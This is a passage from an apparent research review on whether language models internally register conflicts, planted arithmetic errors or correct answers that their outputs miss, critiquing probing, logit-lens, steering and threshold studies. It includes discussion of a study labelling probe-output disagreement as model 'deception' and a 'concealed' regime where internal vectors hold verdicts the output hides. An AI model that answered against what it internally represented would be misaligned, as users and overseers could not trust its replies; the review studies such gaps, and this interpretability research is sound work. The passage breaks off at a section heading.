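A probe that predicts which side a model will choose cannot show that the model registers a conflict, because the prediction doesn't require detecting one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested directly whether a model registers conflict. They collected 5,781 items with six types of conflict, made a consistent version of each, and trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell the two versions apart. For most conflict types, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers.

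They read this as strong awareness of conflict. But they made most of the consistent versions by removing evidence. In one item, the question is which university a researcher attended in 2030. According to one document, he was at Cleveland State in the early 2000s, and according to another, he completed 14 years at Macquarie in 2038. The consistent version of such an item keeps only the documents that fit a single date. Items of this type have 2.26 documents on average, so the consistent version will often contain just one, and a probe could do well by detecting a shorter prompt. The paraphrase control in the Qwen experiment guards against this because it keeps two documents in both conditions.

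Results on subtler conflicts give another reason for doubt. The probe did well across the layers when documents openly affirmed or denied the same claim, but stayed near chance when news articles differed only in emphasis and choice of facts. Llama may not represent that kind of conflict, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe misses. Either way, much of the probe's success on open contradictions may come from their wording.

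Even a sound detection result would not explain the model's answer. Conflicts over dates were among the earliest the probe detected, yet Llama answered only 19.5% of those questions correctly. When it summarised documents about different people with the same name, the first document accounted for an estimated 69.0% of the influence on the summary. A model could register a conflict and still rely mostly on the document that came first.

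Yang and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy on the date questions to 38.7% by steering its vectors towards the average of the states it reaches when it reads each document alone. This direction is meant to correct the model's tendency to favour the first document, and the researchers built it without using the conflict probe. The improvement therefore suggests that uneven use of the documents matters, but it does not show whether the detected conflict has any effect.

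### Conflicts that end before the answer

A conflict inside a model may also be over by the time the model answers. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, followed competing answers through the layers of 18 language models. One of their tasks asks for the capital of a state or country whose largest city is a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for Illinois. They read every layer through the unembedding matrix, a method called the logit lens, and at each layer ℓ computed

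Δ(ℓ) = log p(correct) − log p(wrong)

where the probabilities are those that layer ℓ would give. Δ is positive when Springfield is ahead and negative when Chicago is.

The "change of mind" score measures how far a model moves away from the wrong answer. Suppose Δ runs −0.5, −2, −1 and +1.5 over four layers. Chicago's largest lead is 2 and Springfield finishes ahead, so the score is 2. If Δ never falls below zero, the score is 0. A model that goes from −3 to a final −1 also scores 2, even though it still answers Chicago, so interpreting the score requires knowing the final answer. A second measure, "time to decision", is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

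On questions about capitals with a tempting wrong answer, OLMo-2 13B favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one by the end. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the wrong city at every layer, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one. When the wrong city was not tempting, all three models favoured the right one at every layer. The pattern was less consistent on other tasks. Tempting wrong answers did not raise the change-of-mind score on logic puzzles or on questions with gender stereotypes.

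In OLMo's case, competition in the middle layers is part of how the model reaches a correct answer. A reply of "Springfield" doesn't mention Chicago, but by then the model no longer favours Chicago, so there is no unresolved conflict to disclose. Comparing a middle-layer measurement with the final answer would wrongly suggest that the model's internal judgement had failed to reach the output.

*PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the logit lens shows what is present at a layer, not what the model uses, and that information the later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Chicago's lead in a middle layer is therefore not quite a provisional answer. A variant of the lens with a trained correction for each layer gave similar results on the models for which one was available, so the results are less likely to be a simple artefact.

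Competition can also end in the wrong answer, even when the model had the right one at an earlier layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that, when the examples in a prompt are misleading, the accuracy of answers read from successive layers peaks midway and then falls. Similarly, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that when models count the letters in a word, they encode the correct count but late layers suppress it.

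To show that a model retains information but doesn't use it, researchers have to find that information at the end of the computation, alongside an answer that contradicts it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing this. In one test with competing variables, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing.

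Two clashing documents make the distinction harder to draw, because the prompt keeps both answers available. Even if 1985 has completely displaced 1922 at the position where the model writes its reply, the vectors at Document 1's positions still carry 1922, and later tokens can draw on them. In one of Assefa and Cho's examples, Qwen dated the first Pokémon game to 1989. When they steered it towards disclosure, it gave both documents' dates, 1996 and 1989, and said that they disagreed. The original run may have contained an unused sign of the conflict, or the steering may have made the model compare the documents for the first time. To find out which, researchers would need to train a probe to distinguish conflicting documents from matched documents that agree, then apply it to the original run after one date had displaced the other.

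## Does a registered error or conflict change the model's confidence or accuracy?

An internal sign of an error matters more if it lowers the model's confidence or helps it answer correctly. Goel and colleagues looked for both effects by planting wrong numbers in multi-step arithmetic. A program can compute the correct value at each step, so they knew exactly where each error was.

### Planting a wrong number

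They generated 500 word problems from 12 templates on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. Each problem takes two to four steps, and the prompt shows the answers to earlier steps as if the model had already given them. These answers are all correct in the clean version of a problem. To make a corrupted version, a program changes one answer to a wrong number and recalculates any later steps from it. Planting the error at different steps gave 900 corrupted versions, which brought the total to 1,400 traces with the 500 clean ones.

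The five kinds of error were adding one to the correct value, using the wrong operation, giving the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and confusing a percentage with its complement (70% instead of 30%).

The main test paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one that differed only in the first answer. The researchers trained probes on every layer of five model variants, two of which were Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning.

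### Detection and failure prediction

The study uses the probe's score s in two separate comparisons:

detection = P(s for a corrupted run > s for a clean run)

failure prediction = P(s for a corrupted run that ends wrongly > s for one that recovers)

Both are AUROCs, and a tie counts as half a win.

Suppose a probe scores one clean run and one corrupted run for each of four problems. It gives every clean run 0.1 and every corrupted run 0.9. Every corrupted run scores higher than every clean run, so detection is 1. Two of the corrupted runs end with a wrong answer and two recover, but all four have the same score. Every comparison between those two groups is therefore a tie, and failure prediction is 0.5. A probe can detect errors perfectly without giving any information about which ones will affect the answer.

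Goel and colleagues found something close to this. The last column of the table gives the best detection score from six measures of uncertainty in the model's token probabilities.

| Model | Detection, last token | Detection, average over tokens | Failure prediction | Detection from output uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
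| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

These results do not show that the models were withholding correct answers. The researchers trained the probe to recognise a wrong number in the prompt, and a model could register that a number is wrong without working out the right one. The detection probe predicted failure at close to chance, but the researchers never trained a probe to predict failure, and another direction in the same vectors might do so.

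### How many failures were there to predict?

The models answered only 23% to 31% of these problems correctly when the prompt had no planted error. The paper reports that planting an error lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, but its detailed figures for Qwen3-4B show a smaller drop, from 29.1% to 27.9%.

Those percentages match 25 and 24 correct answers out of 86 problems, so this part of the study seems to have used far fewer than the full 500. A run counts as a failure only if the model was right with the clean prompt and wrong with the corrupted one, so Qwen3-4B can have had at most 25 failures.

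The comparison group is also a problem. The paper calls the runs in this group "recovered", but its formula includes every corrupted run that isn't a failure, even those where the model was wrong with both prompts. For Qwen3-4B, runs that were wrong with both prompts would make up 61% to 72% of the group. Even a signal that perfectly identified wrong final answers would then score only 0.64 to 0.70 at predicting failure.

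If the researchers instead kept only problems the model solved from a clean prompt, the groups would be very small. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B's percentages correspond to 11 correct answers from clean prompts and one from corrupted prompts, so at most one run could have recovered. The near-chance failure scores are therefore much weaker evidence than the high detection scores.

The small drop in accuracy also has two possible explanations. The models may have solved the problems from the original question and made little use of the planted number, or they may have registered that the number was wrong and discounted it. In the second case, the error signal would be helping to keep the answer correct, yet failure prediction could still be 0.5 because every corrupted run had a similarly high score.

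### Does the probe detect an error or an odd number?

Two controls support the detection result. Keeping all versions of each problem together in either the training or the test data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Training on four kinds of error and testing on the fifth always gave scores above 0.91. For errors that only added one to the correct answer, the scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.992.

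But the text alone contains a strong clue. A probe on the vectors averaged over all the prompt's tokens reached about 0.91 at layer 0, before the model had moved any information between positions. At that point, the average reflects only which tokens appear in the prompt, so it cannot reflect a check of the arithmetic.

Goel and colleagues give more weight to the result at the last token, where the score starts at 0.5 and rises by about 0.4 after one layer. But if every prompt ends with the same token, the score at layer 0 has to be 0.5, and the first layer can raise it by copying information about the unusual number to that position, without computing whether the number is right.

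The error-type control doesn't fully rule this out, because all the problems come from the same 12 templates. For example, if correct answers in a template are usually round numbers, adding one or using the wrong operation will often produce an unusual number. A stronger test would use the same number as a correct answer in one problem and a wrong answer in another.

### Confidence barely changes

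The models' token probabilities changed much less than the probe's score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best measure of output uncertainty distinguished corrupted runs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.622. For Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning, peak entropy, the highest uncertainty over any single token, was usually somewhat lower on corrupted runs than on clean ones (AUROC 0.308).

The models' wording changed even less. The four variants without extended reasoning never hedged, in 258 runs each. One reason may be that the replies were short. Qwen3-4B averaged 18.4 tokens in the standard corrupted condition.

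When asked for a confidence score out of ten, the models gave scores that clustered at the two ends of the scale. According to the paper, answers with very low and very high confidence were wrong about equally often. The paper gives no figures for the clustering or the error rates, so these claims are hard to assess. The models gave so few correct answers that the study could also have missed a modest difference in error rates. Asking for a confidence score didn't make the models more accurate.

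Extended reasoning left detection almost unchanged, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 12.8% on clean prompts and 1.2% on corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a widening gap between the internal signal and the answer. But the replies averaged only 89.5 tokens, which is short for extended reasoning, so a length limit may have cut many of them off before the final answer.

Before running the test, the researchers had also predicted that a persistent error signal would indicate failure better than a brief peak. They compared the highest probe score across the steps with the share of steps on which the score passed a threshold. Neither predicted failure. This is unsurprising if nearly all corrupted runs stay above the threshold, because persistence is then almost the same for runs that fail and runs that recover.

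### Acting on the alarm

The researchers then monitored the model with the probe during a run and tried one of three responses when the probe's score passed the threshold. With "reprompt", they told the model to recheck its work. With "replace-prior", they had it answer the previous step again. With "branch-and-pick", they sampled several possible next steps and kept the one with the lowest error score.

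On 65 runs with Qwen2.5-3B, they counted wrong answers that became right ("rescued") and right answers that became wrong ("broken"):

| Response to the alarm | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 |
| Replace-prior | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

Branch-and-pick also rescued four runs and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper highlights this result, but four changes are too few to show that the method is safe. Even if each change were equally likely to help or harm, all four would help one time in 16.

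Replace-prior worked best on wrong units, where it rescued seven runs and broke one. On percentage errors, it rescued two and broke four. The paper suggests choosing a response based on the type of error, but it includes only 9 to 16 runs of each type and no classifier to identify the type in a new run.

After replace-prior, the alarm went off in 32% to 39% of runs, down from 96% to 100%. Accuracy didn't rise in proportion, which Goel and colleagues take as evidence that the state the probe detects may not be the immediate cause of wrong answers. But accuracy was only 4 to 8 percentage points higher on clean prompts than on corrupted ones, so repairing the prompt could not have raised it much more than that. The net gain of five runs out of 65, or 7.7 points, is already near the top of that range.

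### When the probe can name the right answer

Detecting that something is wrong is different from holding the correct answer. In the competing-variables test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the probe had to identify the correct answer. The prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and, after 256 filler tokens, another to KEY2. After more filler, the prompt requests the word for KEY1.

The final-layer probe's 73.9% success rate covers only errors in which Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong word from the list of possible answers. With twice as much filler, the rate fell to 39.0%. In a harder version, the prompt changed the value of one key several times and asked for the first value. In that version, the probe was right on 35.4% of such errors with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer filler.

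The 2% chance rate is for a random guess among all of the roughly 50 possible words, but the prompt narrows the options. A probe that detected only the two assigned words and picked one at random would be right half the time. In the harder version, an example prompt gives three values, so a random guess among them would be right a third of the time. Only the 73.9% result is clearly above these stricter baselines.

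Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy at a distance of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model could evidently answer correctly when the information was nearby. But each repetition supplied the answer again, so the improvement doesn't show that the model still held the original copy.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used a stricter baseline. Their prompts paired eight names with eight tasks, added 64 random tokens and asked for the task paired with one of the names. They fitted probes on some runs, chose the layer on others, and tested on a third set. A probe had to exceed 12.5% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing at random among the eight tasks in the prompt.

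The study tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, 14 of which made enough errors to analyse. When these models answered wrongly, the probe identified the correct task 19.6 percentage points more often than the 12.5% baseline (95% interval: 10.1 to 29.6 points). The median success rate was 29%, so for a typical model the probe missed the correct task in most errors. The description "the model knew but did not say" may fit some of these errors, but it would fit the full set poorly.

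Ravulapalli and colleagues also kept the eight pairs fixed and changed only the name in the question. A probe that responded only to the words in the prompt would stay at 12.5%. The probes beat this by an average of 37.1 points, so they were sensitive to which name the question asked about. The description of this test doesn't limit it to wrong answers, so it is stronger evidence about the probes in general than about what remains in the model when it answers wrongly.

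Because this probe names a task, the researchers could compare its choice with the model's answer. They gave each run a score c:

c = probe confidence, if the probe and model agree

c = −probe confidence, if they disagree

This score separated correct answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC. Probe confidence alone improved on the model's confidence by only 0.003, so the useful warning was a mismatch between the internal signal and the answer rather than a strong signal by itself. The score's advantage over the entropy of the output probabilities was smaller, at 0.025, and its interval included zero. Much of the practical benefit may therefore be available from that entropy, without a probe.

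In a separate test on eight models, the researchers steered each model towards the probe's answer whenever the two disagreed. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Steering in random directions at the same strength corrected 2% to 18% of errors, which suggests that the choice of direction mattered. Steering towards the probe's answer also turned some correct answers into errors, because the probe was sometimes wrong. A repeat experiment with fixed settings corrected at most 18.9% of errors on four small models outside the Pythia family.

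Similar gaps appear in tests with natural questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that models often choose the wrong option even though their internal vectors encode the right one.

### Predicting the outcome directly

A probe trained to predict failure can do better than one trained to detect corruption. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested five models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on science, reading and common-sense questions. They corrupted the prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences, but kept the information needed to identify the correct answer.

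A linear probe on the first layer's output predicted, with an average AUROC of 0.78, which damaged prompts would lead to failure. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught 2.6 times as many failures as flagging 10% at random. An early internal state can therefore contain information about whether the model will recover, which the arithmetic study did not find with its detection probe.

However, the amount of damage may explain much of the result. Garg and Beck pooled prompts with 10% to 100% of the editable text damaged, and accuracy fell as the damage increased. A probe that estimated the number of missing or altered words could therefore predict failure without any information about how the model handled them. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the amount and type of damage would show how much the internal state adds to the prediction.

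The experiments on small models trained only on number sequences did hold the amount of damage constant. In those models, the similarity between the internal states for a damaged prompt and its clean version predicted recovery with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.95. But the method requires the clean prompt, which a user with a damaged one usually doesn't have.

A probe's training target also matters for unanswerable questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe appears to separate answerable from unanswerable questions much better than another probe predicts correct abstention (declining to answer an unanswerable question). Answerability and abstention are different properties, since a model may decline an answerable question because it doesn't know the answer, or attempt an unanswerable one because the wording prompts a guess. A difference between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the model decided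 to abstain and then answered anyway. Testing whether an internal sign of unanswerability or low confidence influences abstention requires an intervention.

### Internal disagreement and unstable answers

Some studies do find a link between internal conflict and behaviour. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained separate probes on examples of rule-based ethics (deontology) and ethics based on consequences (utilitarianism). They then measured how strongly the two probes disagreed about a scenario:

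C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂)

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two probes. Each probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|. If one probe gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so C is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the second probe gives 0.5 instead, its confidence is zero, so C is also zero.

The researchers sampled ten replies to each scenario and measured the entropy of the model's choices. Ten identical choices have zero entropy, while an even split between two options has an entropy of 1. Higher probe disagreement went with higher entropy in all three models they tested:

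| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | Effect size (d) | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.58 | 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 0.57 | 200 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 0.54 | 62 |

The d column gives the difference in average entropy between high- and low-conflict scenarios, measured in standard deviations. The effects are moderate, and a correlation of 0.362 corresponds to about 13% of the variation in entropy. The effects may also overstate the relationship across ordinary scenarios, because Xu and colleagues sampled from the quarter with the most disagreement and the quarter with the least.

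The sample sizes are also not fully explained. The researchers started with 200 scenarios for Mistral and Llama but kept only 62 for each, saying that they removed cases without valid choices. Yet they also report that fewer than 5% of replies lacked a clear choice. That is fewer than 100 of the 2,000 replies for each model, too few to explain the loss of 138 scenarios even if each unclear reply ruled out a different one.

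Xu and colleagues warn that they did not control for difficulty. A hard or ambiguous scenario could make the probes disagree and the model's choices vary, without either causing the other. The study also did not control for perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text) or for the answer margin and other measures of output uncertainty.

In later checks, the probes' predictions often changed when the researchers reworded a scenario without changing its meaning, so they partly depended on wording. Steering the model along the probe directions changed whether it preferred option A or B, but didn't improve its ethical accuracy.

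Controlling for the answer margin would help show whether the probes predict anything that can't be predicted from the output alone. It would not settle whether internal conflict affects the answer, because conflict may make choices less stable by narrowing the margin. In that case, the correlation could disappear after this control even though conflict was part of the cause. Comparing equally difficult scenarios would be a better first step towards a causal test.

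In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) studied how models respond when someone challenges their opinion. Each model first rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. It then saw a counterclaim from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with one of four strengths of evidence. This produced 192 combinations per model.

They measured persuasion as

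(change towards the counterclaim) / (source level × evidence level)

A two-point change in response to the weakest source and evidence scores 2, while the same change in response to the strongest source and evidence scores 2/16, or 0.125. The correlations use the absolute value of this score, so a move away from the counterclaim counts as much as a move towards it.

For Qwen3.5-9B, larger values correlated with a larger gap between the model's reported confidence and the certainty in its output probabilities (r = 0.18). For Llama-3.3-70B, they correlated with larger changes in entropy after the challenge (r = 0.19). Each relationship accounts for only about 3% to 4% of the variation. The Qwen correlation varied by type of claim, from −0.41 for clearly false claims to 0.45 for overstated ones.

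Qi and Lerman suggest that Qwen's behaviour is linked to miscalibration and Llama's to changes in uncertainty. Their robustness check, which used ranks instead of raw values, weakens this distinction because Qwen's behaviour correlated more strongly with entropy change (0.333) than with the confidence gap (0.255).

This study calculates "internal uncertainty" from the model's probabilities for the seven possible ratings, not from a probe on earlier internal states. Those probabilities will usually change when the model changes its rating, so a link between persuasion and entropy change is partly expected. Because the 192 combinations reuse the same 12 claims, they are not independent tests. The correlations also don't control for each claim's difficulty or the model's initial uncertainty about it, and either could explain why some ratings moved more than others.

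## How much of the gap is a misplaced answer threshold?

A model with a threshold offset switches from NO to YES at the wrong point. A probe can then be more accurate than the model's answers even though the model's output scores hold much of the same information. Liu and colleagues found hints of this in 2023 when they compared probes with queries, but they did not measure thresholds.

### Three kinds of disagreement

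Liu and colleagues asked whether a model "lies" when a probe contradicts its output. In one of their examples, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe rates "no" as more likely.

They described three kinds of disagreement. In "confabulation", the model has high confidence in a wrong answer and the probe has low confidence. In "deception", both have high confidence, but only the probe is right. They use the word "deception" for consistency with earlier papers and do not claim that the model intends anything. In "heterogeneity", the probe is more accurate on some groups of questions and the query is more accurate on others.

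The accuracy figures for GPT-J show how much the probe's advantage varied. The last row uses a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 separate questions.

| GPT-J | BoolQ (search questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

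On SciQ, the average beats the probe by nearly two points, so the output probabilities contained information that the linear probe missed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model represents the truth internally and the output merely distorts it.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When a calibrated system gives answers 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. GPT-J's probes came close to this, but its queries were calibrated reasonably well on SciQ and poorly on the other two datasets.

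Better calibration doesn't always change an answer. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.99 when 0.6 would be fair. Lowering that to 0.6 corrects the confidence, but the answer is still "true". Only a correction that crosses 0.5 changes the answer, and a model that leans towards "true" on every question needs many such corrections.

This may be what happened on CREAK, where the queries scored about 50%. CREAK was also the only set with many "deception" cases. A model that confidently called nearly every claim true would be confidently wrong on the false ones, and with a good probe, each of those errors would look like deception. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, but Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought a better prompt, especially for CREAK, could substantially change the results.

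The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, querying it beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues built a test that makes a threshold fault easy to see. They took 30 logical structures, each a chain of 8 to 16 reasoning steps, and made a version of each in 20 topics, for a total of 600 arguments. The model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows.

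Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs by a single edit. Of the 600 foils, 527 reverse the conclusion's polarity, for example by adding or removing a "not". Another 46 replace an entity with another one from the premises, and 27 exchange parts of the sentence. For example, "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" becomes a claim that the module builds and the application is tested. A language model wrote these foils under fixed rules, so the researchers added 503 foils that a program generated without a language model.

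Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 balanced trials and all 503 extra foils, so its accuracy on the balanced set was 50%. But its answer margin ranked valid conclusions above foils with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964.

They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every structure had served as the test. Otherwise, the probe could rely on patterns within a structure. For example, if the true conclusion of one structure always contained "not", a probe trained on that structure in 19 topics could identify the foil in the twentieth from that word alone. The probe scored at least 0.90 on every held-out structure.

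A false conclusion can also look implausible on its own. The probe scored 0.962 with the matching premises, 0.817 with no premises, and 0.828 with another argument's premises. Negated sentences were the main problem, since a probe given only the candidate conclusion scored 0.933 on them. For foils that swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model relates conclusions to premises, but plausibility accounts for a good part of the overall score. Villuri and colleagues report this check for the probe, and plausibility may also have raised the margin's score of 0.887.

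Their maze task removes that clue. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and proposes a final position. The researchers made the false positions by reassigning the true endpoints among paths with the same number of steps so that no path kept its own. Every false position is therefore the correct answer to some other path, and a probe given only the proposed position scores exactly 0.500.

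### Why a threshold can hide a good ranking

For a model limited to YES or NO, the answer A is the sign of the margin m:

A = sign(m)

The cut-off is zero, but a researcher who can read the margins could use any other value t and count an answer as YES when m is above t. With equal numbers of valid and invalid items, the accuracy is

accuracy(t) = ½ × [P(m > t, for valid items) + P(m ≤ t, for invalid items)]

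The AUROC doesn't involve t, so moving the threshold can change the accuracy but not the ranking.

In an invented example, two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. At a threshold of 0, the model answers YES to all four and is right about two. At 3.5, it answers YES to the valid pair and NO to the invalid pair, so it gets all four right. The AUROC is 1 in both cases.

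Villuri and colleagues measure the offset by dividing the average margin by the margins' standard deviation. In the example, that is 3.5 divided by 1.12, or about 3.1 standard deviations. For Qwen3-0.6B, the offset was 4.6 standard deviations, and all 1,200 margins were above zero.

Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the evidence for the two kinds of item lies, and the criterion, c, measures where the cut-off falls between them:

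d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of valid items that get a YES, F is the share of invalid items that get a YES, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model with H = 0.98 and F = 0.84 has a d′ of about 1.06 and is 57% accurate on a balanced set. Another with H = 0.70 and F = 0.30 has almost the same d′ but is 70% accurate, because its criterion is central. When a model answers YES every time, H and F are both 1 and z is infinite, so its sensitivity can't be estimated from the answers, but it can still be estimated from the margins.

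The same theory predicts how much a better threshold can help. If the margins of valid and invalid items form two bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

best possible accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Villuri and colleagues report a d′ of 1.72 for the margins of Qwen3-0.6B. That implies an AUROC of 0.888, almost exactly the measured value, and a best accuracy of about 80.5%.

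### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues tested the repair by choosing a threshold on 29 structures and applying it to the thirtieth, again holding out each structure in turn. The best threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. According to the calculation above, this is about as much as any single threshold could achieve.

The probe was 89.8% accurate, 39.8 percentage points above the model's answers. The new threshold recovered 31.0 of those points, so a misplaced threshold accounted for about 78% of the gap for this model and this prompt.

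Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. If only 10 of 100 conclusions were valid, a cut-off at the median would still produce about 50 YES answers, at least 40 of them wrong. An established way to correct a model's preference for certain labels is to estimate the offset from prompts with meaningless placeholder content. This raised accuracy to only 55.9%.

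Worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. Four examples moved the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUROC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered some items (the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79), but the new order was hardly better overall, so the jump in accuracy does not show that the examples taught the model logic. Extended reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above the ceiling for the original margins, so it probably added computation that the direct answer lacked.

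The offset depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. Across the 90 combinations whose labels had an ordinary meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a large enough offset forces accuracy to 50% however good the ranking is. The margins' AUROC is more informative. Within each model, it varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, which suggests that the prompts mostly shifted the margins and left their order largely intact.

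*Represented but misread* (2026) supports this with a separate test in which researchers deliberately manipulated models' response bias. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition drove the answers to one extreme, the criterion moved reliably every time and sensitivity only 3 times. The separation is not perfect, though. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is, shifts only the criterion. Over 168,000 trials with three models, a higher temperature moved the criterion but also increased sensitivity. A change in how a model answers can therefore alter both, so researchers need to measure the ranking again after any such change.

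Training a model to please its users does not seem to have caused the offset. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning, with a margin AUROC of 0.91. The 4-billion-parameter version had almost no offset.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or undetected

When a model's answers don't distinguish valid items from invalid ones, the margin and the probe together indicate why. Villuri and colleagues describe three regimes:

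| Regime | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Usually ranks well too | A new threshold, or a prompt that moves the margins |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the internal vectors |
| Undetected | Near chance | Near chance | Neither, because there is no verdict for them to recover |

They also call the undetected regime "absence", which is a little too strong, because a linear probe can miss information that the model holds.

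The maze task shows that the method can give a null result when there is little signal to detect. On paths of four to six steps, Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES, and neither its margin (0.538) nor the probe (0.581) did much better than chance.

The threshold account fits the results on shorter paths less well. With two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Since chance is 0.5, the margin lacked more than half of the probe's advantage over chance, and no threshold could recover it. This looks more like concealment than miscalibration, and it occurred on the task that was better protected against surface clues. However, the probe may not have found a finished answer, because a model can reject some foils without adding up the moves. For example, if every move goes left or up, a proposed position to the lower right must be wrong. The 1.7-billion-parameter model fits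 the threshold account better. Its margin scored 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

### What remains in larger models

On the logic test, the threshold problem had largely disappeared by 4 billion parameters:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
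| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin (95% interval) | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's score rises from 85% to 94% because the free-text replies that contained neither YES nor NO are excluded. Villuri and colleagues attribute the rise to a one-parameter correction, but the model already scores 94.3% when it must choose YES or NO with the threshold left at zero, so the fitted threshold adds nothing.

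The probe's remaining advantage in the larger models is small but probably real. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 trials wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe was right on 95.0% of all trials, which implies that replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have fixed those 52 errors but introduced about 30 new ones.

Part of the probe's advantage over the margin could also come from thresholds that differ between arguments. The AUROC compares conclusions from different arguments, and each argument may have its own offset. Suppose one argument has margins of 5 for the valid conclusion and 4 for the foil, and another has margins of 3 and 2. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in each argument, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the first argument's foil scores higher than the second argument's valid conclusion. Comparing conclusions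 only within each argument would show how much of the difference between the margin and the probe comes from these offsets.

Some errors would remain at any threshold. In the remaining 30 combinations, the researchers used arbitrary symbols as labels, for example "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it was higher for nearly every invalid conclusion than for nearly every valid one. If the margins were, say, 2 and 3 for the valid items and 4 and 5 for the invalid ones, no threshold would give more than 50% accuracy, but after reversing the sign, a threshold could separate them perfectly. The model evidently distinguished the conclusions but attached the wrong symbols to them, a fault related to the effects of reversed instructions.

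### When the ranking itself differs

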